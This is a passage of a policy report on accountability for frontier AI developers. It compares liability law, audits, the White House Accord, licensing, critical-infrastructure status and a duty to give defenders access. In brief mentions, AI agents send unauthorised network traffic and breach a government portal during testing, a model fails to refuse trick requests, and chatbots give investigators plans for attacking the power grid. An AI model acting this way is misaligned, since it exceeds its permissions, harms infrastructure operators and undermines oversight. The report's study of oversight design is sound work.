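US law lets people sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. An order to withdraw a dangerous AI model would probably count as such a decision. The law also excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad. The Danish company would therefore probably lose on both grounds.

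This protection exists because officials might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model if they had to compensate every user. But a government could explain its order fully and still be immune from damages.

#### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof too difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce it.

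If the water utility were in Portugal and its pump controls were new, a resident who became ill could have a good claim against the manufacturer of the controls. The utility could not claim, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data not used solely for professional purposes, but not a company's lost revenue. Pump controls sold before the deadline remain under the older rules.

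A claim against the AI developer would be harder. A model is not defective just because a criminal misused it, so the resident would have to show that it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect, perhaps because its safeguards were weak. The resident could not rely on the refusal, because a developer that supplied nothing did not supply a defective product. The directive also would not help the Danish company, because a government order, not a defect, stopped its model from working.

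### Whether existing pressures are enough

Defenders of the present system can argue that the gap is exaggerated because customers, publicity, courts and legislators already discipline developers. The Medicare case is good evidence for this view. OpenAI apologised, began monitoring training runs in real time and promised to notify victims immediately. A few days before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. It was also spending more than $500,000 a day to review old incidents. Australia announced plans for a regulator within seven weeks of the public disclosure.

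Those are real changes, and no court had to order them. But the pressure began only after OpenAI reported itself, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face. A company that never looked for such breaches would have faced less pressure. Australian politicians also had a popular public institution to defend, and many Australians were already worried about AI. The Straits Times cited an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A breach at a small supplier of water pumps would probably have received much less attention.

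The argument is weakest for the invented water utility. Its application was refused, so it can't put pressure on the developer by leaving, as a customer could. Newspapers seldom report a rejected application, and a court would probably dismiss the claim. The Danish company has a little more influence. It can buy from a different supplier next time, and if enough foreign customers do so, American developers have a reason to lobby against sudden withdrawals. That might help prevent the next order, but it would not cover the losses from the blackout.

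Making developers liable for all these losses could easily make things worse. A developer that had to compensate every utility it refused might stop offering restricted models to anyone, and one that had to pay for every attack involving its model might block work that defenders need. The water utility's strongest demand is therefore for an explanation, because a developer can explain a refusal to an independent body without having to cover the losses of every town it turns away.

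## Proposals for industry self-regulation and independent audit

No independent body reviews a developer's reasons for refusing a hospital or a water utility. Several proposals would add outside scrutiny without needing Congress to act, through an organisation that developers run jointly, through auditors, or through plans and decisions that companies put on record. Most cover dangerous releases and contain little about refusals.

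### An industry body grown out of Glasswing

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser to technology companies who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, proposes turning Project Glasswing into a permanent, industry-wide body. The body would have its own board and funding, so that OpenAI could join without submitting to Anthropic. It would test new models quickly, using methods that developers knew in advance.

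The essay does not specify what happens when a model fails. It proposes that the findings bind developers but rejects a licensing system that would slow releases. Developers can ignore a body that has no power to hold back a release, and a body with that power is effectively a licensing body. The essay also describes Glasswing's partners as vetting Mythos, when they mainly used it to look for flaws in software. Knowing how to repair a router does not qualify Cisco's engineers to judge a rival developer's model. The essay also does not propose seats for the infrastructure operators that Glasswing left out at first.

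According to the essay, self-regulation is more credible when its assessors are expert and independent, participation is broad, companies that stay out are at a disadvantage, and a regulator, insurer or court gives weight to its judgements. Two American bodies show how this can work.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises firms that sell securities. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells them to the public to join. FINRA examines its members and can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Members comply because expulsion would put them out of business.

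Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they expected a meltdown at one plant to turn the public against all of them. No law requires utilities to join. Teams that include engineers from other plants inspect and grade each station about every two years. The grades are confidential, but the utilities' chief executives see them, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Federal law also requires all reactor owners to help pay for a large accident at any reactor, with a maximum of more than $100 million for each reactor they own.

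Even so, pressure from other utilities was not enough at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management privately for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down, which INPO had no power to do. INPO then wrote to the company's directors demanding changes, and the top executives soon left.

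AI developers share one of the nuclear utilities' motives, since an attack on a power grid with one company's model would probably bring new rules for all of them. But they don't have to pay for each other's accidents, and they compete much more fiercely. A nuclear utility in the 1980s had its own territory and lost little by teaching a neighbour to run a reactor safely, whereas OpenAI could lose customers to Anthropic by admitting a weakness. Chinese developers of open-weight models could decline to join. The Commerce Department shut down two models in June, but it acted under export law, without published safety standards that an industry body could help its members meet.

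Instead of a specialist regulator, the essay proposes relying on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which lets the FTC act against deceptive business practices. A company that publicly joins a code and then breaks it may have deceived its customers. The Digital Advertising Alliance works this way and has taken more than 120 compliance actions. This approach needs no new law, but it applies only to companies that have promised something. A developer could refuse to join, or leave before a difficult test. If the code didn't cover how members choose between applicants, a rejected water utility could not accuse a member of breaking it.

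A public regulator also protects outsiders from a self-regulatory body's members. The essay warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel, with newcomers seeking licences that Anthropic and other established companies have reason to withhold. FINRA's members cannot easily shut out competitors this way, because the SEC has to approve their rules. The SEC's supervision is also a major reason courts have largely declined to apply antitrust law to those rules. AI developers that agreed on release standards among themselves would not have this protection from antitrust law.

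### Evaluators inside the developers

Independent audits can go ahead without agreement among rival companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This would be a real improvement, because evaluators usually get limited access to a model, little technical information and little time.

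Having evaluators on site could also help reveal trouble earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. An evaluator in the building in May might have asked about the traffic, though the engineers who saw it were there too and missed its wider significance.

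In October Rosenbacke and colleagues still described Anthropic's arrangement as a plan. As far as they could see, no laboratory had yet explained who outside the company could stop anything. Publishing the evaluators' names, start date and contract terms would show whether the companies had kept their promises.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that bank supervisors have three things the plan leaves out: pay that the bank can't cut off, a known series of steps from raising a question to issuing an order, and the power to act, such as by freezing a product. They propose a supervisor who could halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level.

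This power would rest on a contract at first, and a developer might withdraw if a stop threatened years of work. A supervisor may also be too cautious to use the power. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Stopping a release would not help a hospital whose application a developer had rejected. But an evaluator with an employee's access could read the rejected applications and report, for example, that staff approved existing customers more often than equally qualified new applicants. The evaluator's contract would have to allow this, and the pledges were about safety rather than how developers choose customers.

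### What auditors check and who pays them

An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, and developers mostly write their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that the wording of these standards can be vague enough for a company to put release ahead of its own safeguards. It cites an allegation that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated "High" for cyber risk. The group wants developers to write safety cases, as the aviation and energy industries do. In a safety case, a developer might claim that only approved users can get an exploit from its model, then set out its evidence, assumptions and remaining doubts, so an auditor could test each part.

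Payment can bias an auditor even without a bribe. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer that decides each year whether to rehire it. A harsh report could cost the auditor $10 million over the next five years. The auditor might never write anything false, but it could choose an easier test or interpret unclear results in the developer's favor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron, which paid it millions for auditing and consulting. Both firms collapsed after the scandal over Enron's accounting.

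Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, provide better evidence. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing how auditors were paid.

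Rosenbacke and colleagues also favour a pooled fund managed by an independent body. Developers would still provide the money, but none of them could punish a critical evaluator by cutting off its pay. By contrast, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. It asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have money and access. The public could then read the reviews, but if developers can choose among the qualified evaluators, they can still avoid the strict ones.

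### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The agency must consider auditors' skill and conflicts of interest, and have a procedure for removing bad ones. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, who may take payment from the company they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

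In a much stronger early version of the law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models and could have withdrawn the certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have given developers a good reason to seek certification, but it would have made it harder for a resident poisoned by an attack on a water plant to win a lawsuit. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, which is fairer to the resident but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

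The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The final version dropped that ban, so auditors can ask for a job as soon as the audit ends, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Illinois will make audits compulsory from 2028, possibly a year before California's register opens.

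While writing the criteria for SB 813, California's agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults others "as appropriate", including consumer groups, labour groups and companies that operate AI systems. A hospital might therefore be consulted, but it is not guaranteed a place. The audits cover a model's risks and a company's controls, so a hospital on a working group would have to argue that they should also cover decisions about access.

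### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use.
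2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requirement covers breaches during internal testing, such as the one at Australia's Medicare portal.

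But the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass audits that examined different things. The auditor reports to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. If the directors ignored a warning that an agent could get into hospital networks, the hospitals might never hear of it.

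*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In principle the FTC could treat the Accord as a public promise and act against a signatory that never hired an auditor. It would be harder to act against one that hired a lenient auditor, because the Accord does not define a good audit.

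Most of what had followed by late October was preparation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation and many of the Accord's other principles. The Accord does not commit to legislation and mentions only that legislation may make sense over time. The President's Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the FTC's chairman, is to consult infrastructure providers and public interest groups before it reports around the beginning of February 2027. This consultation gives operators a chance to comment but no role in overseeing the companies.

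The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to say little at the meetings.

### Plans filed before a crisis

Audits are meant to prevent accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) examines what happens when prevention fails. Developers have rules for their own dangerous models, but neither a developer nor a power company knows what the other would do in an emergency.

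Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

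Suppose the scenario is a stolen model that can take over a common make of pump controller. The developer plans to warn the manufacturer within six hours and assumes that utilities will disconnect their controllers the same day. A utility with 30 remote pumping stations and two technicians reports that disconnecting its controllers would take four days. With both plans on file, the authority could arrange extra crews in advance.

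Good plans could earn companies government contracts or lighter regulation, and a company might lose a deposit if it failed to act as promised. Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they could not carry out, that the exercise could create false confidence, and that industry or officials might gain control over which scenarios are chosen. Rewards for good plans would also favour organisations that can afford planners, unless small utilities could file joint plans.

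The paper supports its case with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing once they were unsure where the danger point lay. This is only indirect evidence, because a registry would reveal other people's plans, not the danger point. Unlike most of these proposals, the registry gives operators a formal role. Operators could learn from it what help to expect from a developer during an attack, though not why that developer had refused them a model.

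### A register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a register of a developer's consequential decisions, which the developer could start by itself. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, with the outcome added later. A supervisor would read the full entries. The public would get a summary with the decision-maker's name but not the names of those who objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

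The paper doesn't include refused applications among its examples, but its definition of a decision seems broad enough to cover them. An entry for the hypothetical water utility would show who rejected its application and whether anyone suggested sending a contractor. Investigators could at least request that entry after the attack.

Naming people can also make them too cautious. The paper mentions surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Likewise, an employee who approves a small utility may be named if a login leaks, but she will rarely be blamed for a refusal. The paper proposes judging whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, whatever its outcome. That would help only if reviewers examined refusals as carefully as approvals.

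The paper also asks developers to explain publicly who inside the company can stop a dangerous system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. Each answer must name a person, give a date and a measurable number, and describe a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has done so. A small independent body would publish which answers met this standard.

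The proposed body would have five to seven members, including one from a sector that uses AI and none from the companies or funds it judged. No funder could supply more than 20% of its money, so it would need at least five funders. It could not stop a release or impose a fine, and would depend on customers and investors to avoid companies that gave poor answers. A developer with a model that every bank wanted could probably withstand a bad verdict. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the proposal.

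### Seats for operators and the public

Judged by the five tests of legitimacy, the proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Authorisation | Competence | Even-handedness | Published reasons | Means of challenge | Seats for operators and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing-based body | Its members' consent | Would need to hire evaluators | Standard tests, but a risk of a cartel | Test methods known in advance | None described | None proposed |
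| Embedded evaluators | The developer's permission | Strong on models | Depends on who pays and appoints them | A public review, under Anthropic's policy | None described for outsiders | None |
| California's auditors | State law | State criteria for designated auditors | Limits on conflicts of interest | Public criteria, but no general duty to publish audits | Anyone can report an auditor | Consultation, at the agency's discretion |
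| White House Accord | The companies' and President's agreement | Each company chooses its auditor | No common method | No duty to publish findings | None | None |
| Scenario registry | A public authority, if a government creates one | Includes operators' knowledge | May favour those who can afford planners | Scenarios public, plans probably restricted | None described | Operators file plans |
| Decision register and independent body | Voluntary at first | A mix of fields | No seats for those it judges | Summaries and verdicts | A judged company can reply; outsiders have no appeal | One seat for a sector that uses AI |

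California's laws have the strongest authorisation because an elected legislature passed them, but they regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one. The other proposals depend largely on the consent of the companies being examined, except the registry, which a government would have to set up. None of them lets an operator appeal a refusal.

FINRA has managed with more people from outside the securities industry than industry representatives on its board, which could reassure developers who worry that outsiders on an AI governing body would slow it down or leak secrets. However, FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, partly because their remit did not cover the advisory business through which he ran it. An AI body that only tested models could similarly miss unfair decisions about who gets to use them.

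An operator with a seat would have a conflict of interest if it was also applying for access to a model. The seat might also go to a large power company, because a small water utility with two technicians can hardly spare one for meetings. An association of small utilities could instead send a representative, who could stay out of individual applications from the water sector. Patients and water customers would need a separate representative, because they may want an operator to spend more on security than its managers want to. Either representative could ask how many water systems a developer had refused, and whether it had offered them a contractor, without understanding how a model writes an exploit.

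## Proposals for licensing, infrastructure status and a duty to give access

A law can bind companies without their consent, which audits and industry bodies mostly depend on. Karoum (2026), in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, argues that AI is outpacing the institutions meant to govern it and proposes a seven-step plan to govern the most advanced models. Other proposals would use public authority to block dangerous models, protect the AI industry as infrastructure, require developers to give more defenders access to their models, or give a say to countries without their own developers.

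### Licensing and recall by statute

Anthropic says it wants the US government to have the legal power to stop dangerous AI releases, including Anthropic's own. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency that could act on them. The rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold as in Europe, according to Quartz (2026). The power to block releases would apply only to companies above a certain size and to four kinds of risk, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI* lists as biological, cyber, loss of control and automated AI research.

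On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies, or testing organisations they license, would examine new models, and the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. A licence for releases alone would not have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Under OpenAI's weaker blueprint from June, the evaluator could not block a release, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

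*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a licensing system could develop in stages:

1. The developer tells the regulator about a large training run in advance, and later has to submit a safety case for it.
2. Independent testers, such as government AI institutes, examine the trained model.
3. The regulator decides whether the tests show that the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe.
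4. If they do not, it can require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer. For a cyber-capable model, the regulator would still have to decide how much failure to accept. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed to refuse about one in twelve of OpenAI's trick requests. Whether that is safe enough depends on how many of those requests the automated filters catch and how much damage the rest could do to, say, a hospital network.

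Hot Air's summary says only that blocking would follow "a defined administrative process". American drug law shows what such a process could look like. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intends to reject a drug, the manufacturer can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard, but must offer a prompt hearing. A recall of Mythos under similar rules could take effect as fast as the June export order, but officials would have to defend their evidence soon afterwards. Only the developer would have a right to that hearing unless Congress also let users take part. An electricity company halfway through its repairs, for example, could give the regulator information that the developer may not have.

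#### Why not wait for something to go wrong?

The usual alternative to licensing is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance and compensation funds assume somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is catastrophic. There is also reason to doubt existing safeguards. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November that investigators posing as attackers had obtained workable plans for attacking the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours. A plan is much less than a working exploit, but anyone could use these products.

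A statute could also be more predictable than the present arrangement. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warned at the June panel covered by Broadband Breakfast that a future administration could turn the order's voluntary review into FDA-style approval. By the end of that month Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thought this had already happened. Writing in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, and noting that he was not speaking for OpenAI, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute, and calls on Congress to create a new expert agency. War on the Rocks' *When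 the world's at stake* adds the commercial argument that each unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers towards Chinese ones.

#### Delay, capture and models out of reach

If open-weight models are four months behind, a 60-day licensing review uses up half of the defenders' lead. Congress could avoid most of this delay by requiring a licence only for general release, so that approved defenders could start work during the review. But a model could then leak from one of those defenders before anyone has finished testing it.

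The testers would also need far more resources. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for it to assess models systematically. Ball reported that most of CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. AISI took five months to build one simulated company network, and a regulator would need several, including some with pumps and breakers.

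Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Hot Air, a partisan site, goes further and alleges that the testers would come from a network of organisations tied to Anthropic's founders and investors. Whether or not this sweeping charge is true, legislators would have to decide who picks and pays the testers. A separate blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would limit some of the danger. Its rules would cover only a handful of well-resourced developers, which spares newcomers, and would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed them. Like the state laws, they might miss a small company with an unusually good hacking model.

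A developer can also meet licensing requirements without being careful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that is hard for a determined company to game. He quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. If Congress followed that advice, a licence would not prevent a town from suing over a careless release.

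Models that foreign developers give away are the hardest to license. Castro estimated that China was only three to six months behind. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to host an unlicensed model, but it could not remove a copy from an attacker's own machine. Controls on training chips could slow development of the next model, but they would not stop people from using models they have already downloaded. A licence can therefore delay public access to the most dangerous capabilities but not prevent it.

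Bipartisan bills in Congress would require evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), although the President could still veto a bill. California may act first. Its governor has recommended that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through.

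### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US government recognise AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading its cyber security. The sector would include developers, data centres and makers of AI hardware, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group argues that other sectors already depend on AI and that an attack on one part of the AI supply chain could spread through many industries. A thief who stole an unfiltered model could also use it to attack utilities, so the public has a stake in how well the developer protects it.

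Under US law, a sector designated as critical infrastructure gets a lead agency. That agency must assess the sector's risks, share warnings about threats and help during incidents. It can also give companies in the sector priority for federal assistance, but designation doesn't let it set binding rules for them. Power companies face fines because Congress passed a separate law on grid reliability.

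The Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, within an existing sector. Election officials got threat warnings, free security tests and priority for help, while states stayed in charge of elections. In 2025 the federal government stopped funding the centre those officials used to share information about threats. Designation does not guarantee funding, so an AI developer or data centre with the same status could also lose its help.

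The practical change for AI companies might be small, because the current list already has an information technology sector, which CISA leads. But CIRCIA's reporting duties will cover organisations in the recognised sectors, so naming AI as a sector could make it harder for a developer to argue that it was exempt.

Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, a Glasswing partner, wrote in a September commentary for SC Media that the administration has promoted AI through executive orders without designating it as critical infrastructure. In November, MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division* still put the number of critical infrastructure sectors at 16. Rosiek wants designation soon but does not want it to become a "regulatory hammer", which it could not become by itself. Rubrik sells recovery products, so it might benefit from federal support without new rules.

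CISA may not be able to take on another sector. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce and reduced its help to infrastructure operators. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reports that many of its longtime partners no longer trust it for guidance or assistance, and that the White House seems to be sidelining it in an important AI security initiative. If Congress gave CISA no extra staff, the specialists who helped Anthropic protect its models would have less time for water utilities. Better protection at Anthropic would make the utilities somewhat safer, but they would still have no right to ask why the company had refused them access.

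### A duty to give access on fair terms

English courts long ago required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve any traveller who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse. American law applied the same idea to railways and telephone companies, which it calls common carriers. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a carrier must provide service on reasonable request and may not discriminate unreasonably between customers. Customers can complain to the FCC about violations.

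No American law puts a similar duty on AI developers, and Congress would have to pass a statute to create one. Antitrust law is unlikely to do so, since the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with.

At the June panel, Garg of Comcast said he wanted a "public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access, and compared it to the way the industry developed coordinated vulnerability disclosure in the 1990s. The panellists broadly agreed that the companies' internal deliberations were not enough. Garg did not specify a procedure, so the design below is this report's own. Its general duty and its right to complain come from common-carrier law. The ranking rule, the deadlines and all the figures in the example are invented.

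1. A developer that offers a restricted model to any outside defender must publish its eligibility rules, and a regulator must approve them.
2. If there are too few places, the developer ranks eligible applicants by how much public harm their access would probably prevent.
3. It answers within seven days. A refusal must state the reason and offer a safer form of help if one exists.
4. The applicant can appeal to an independent reviewer, who must decide within 14 days.
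5. A public fund pays for operators that cannot afford the work.

#### The water utility applies again

Suppose the hypothetical water utility with two technicians applies for a restricted model under these rules. The developer refuses on the seventh day because the utility has no qualified testing team, but the third step requires the developer to offer an approved contractor. The contractor has one opening left this month, and the developer gives it to a city water company that is already a paying customer.

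The utility appeals. The published rule multiplies the number of people affected, the number of days they would probably go without water after a successful attack, and how much help would reduce the chance of such an attack. For simplicity, this example assumes that both applicants are equally likely to be targeted.

| | People | Days without water | Reduction in the chance of success | Person-days saved per attempted attack |
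|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small utility | 40,000 | 4 | 38 percentage points | about 61,000 |
| City company | 2,000,000 | 0.5 | 3 percentage points | 30,000 |

The city company has a backup treatment plant and already uses a rival model, so the extra help would change little. The small utility's 38 points are the product of an 80% chance that the contractor finds the flaw, a 60% chance that the vendor then patches it in time, and an 80% chance that the technicians install the patch with the contractor's help. The reviewer finds that the developer broke its own rule, so the reviewer gives the place to the utility. The examination can start about three weeks after the application, and the attack in the earlier example came after five months.

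The result depends on rough estimates. If the extra help cut the city's risk by 7 points instead of 3, the city would come first with 70,000 person-days. Applicants would have reason to exaggerate, so a sector regulator should supply or check the numbers. Counting person-days also gives a dialysis patient the same weight as anyone else without tap water, so a legislature or regulator would need to decide how much more to give such patients. Ranking by harm is already public policy in a related field. CISA's October strategy concentrates its resources on infrastructure whose disruption would have the most severe consequences, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*.

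The reviewer could not order the developer to give a login to a utility that cannot keep it secure. The appeal would not guarantee a repair either, because the vendor might still fail to write a patch. But the utility would know why the developer rejected its first application, and someone other than the developer would have checked the reason.

Funding could also follow the model of telephone law, under which carriers pay into a fund that subsidises rural service, including connections for hospitals. If a contractor charged $50,000 to examine each utility, covering 2,000 small utilities would cost $100 million, the maximum Anthropic offered in credits when it launched Glasswing. Unlike credits, money from the fund could pay for people to test and install the fixes.

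#### Is an AI developer like a telephone company?

One weakness of the analogy with telephone companies is that they often had a monopoly, while a hospital that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. A better reason for a duty to give access is that the developer's own model adds to the danger the hospital faces. But this supports a duty to provide some effective protection, such as a contractor or a finished patch, more than a duty to provide the model.

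The published rules would also have to let developers refuse applicants with poor security, as a carrier may refuse dangerous cargo, and developers could overuse that exception. Appeals would reverse some unjustified refusals, provided the reviewer understood both AI security and water systems.

The duty could also backfire, because it starts when a developer offers a model to any outside defender. A developer could avoid it by offering the model to nobody, and defenders would then lose their head start. To reduce this temptation, Congress could let developers charge a fair price and, at first, require them only to explain refusals and allow appeals, not to expand capacity.

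An American statute would probably protect American operators first, so the Danish electricity company that lost its model after an export order would need its own government to bargain on its behalf.

### Shared access among allies and an international agency

*The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) argues that African countries should insist on a strong UN role, because most of them use the most advanced models without producing any and may bear a disproportionate share of the risk from cyberattacks. For a country without a developer, the value of that role depends on whether an international body could give it a warning, a vote or access to the model.

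Shared testing is the easiest of these to arrange. LawAI reports that Germany is setting up an AI security institute that already has technical exchanges with partners in France and Britain and with the EU's AI Office. If allied institutes pooled results, a Portuguese cyber agency could learn, without running its own tests, that a new model breaks into a common pump controller. The agency could then warn water companies, but it could not give them the model. The developer could also still withhold a new version from the testers.

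Countries could get more by bargaining as a group. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join EU members in making access to their markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. The countries could also share test facilities and a system for reporting incidents. The proposal is mainly about safety, but the same bargaining power could secure access to AI for hospitals and grid operators. However, if the countries carried out a threat to close their markets, they would also cut off their own defenders.

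Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Such an agency is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology in areas such as medicine and inspects them to check that they aren't diverting material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* envisages an AI agency with a similar double role, which would promote research and shared access while monitoring whether members enforced common safety rules. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips.

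Such an agency could control the chips. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list that have both civilian and military uses, while one to three companies dominate many steps in the AI supply chain. But nobody can count the copies of a published model the way inspectors count uranium. The paper also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and they would need the United States and China to accept outside inspection. Its other idea is a joint development project, which might give allies a share in the model itself but would keep the United States in the lead.

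IPS Journal mentions another precedent, the International Energy Agency, which a group of oil-importing countries created in 1974 after the first oil shock. Its members agreed to hold reserves and share oil in a severe shortage. A similar agreement on AI could guarantee approved infrastructure defenders 60 days of continued access after an export order, unless the order responded to a danger in their own use. This rule is also hypothetical, and no government has proposed it. It would have let the Danish company keep working on its remaining flaws during the two weeks before the attack.

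The next table compares the proposals on three parts of the accountability gap.

| Proposal | Dangerous release or internal use | Refusal of a defender | Withdrawal by government order |
|---|---|---|---|
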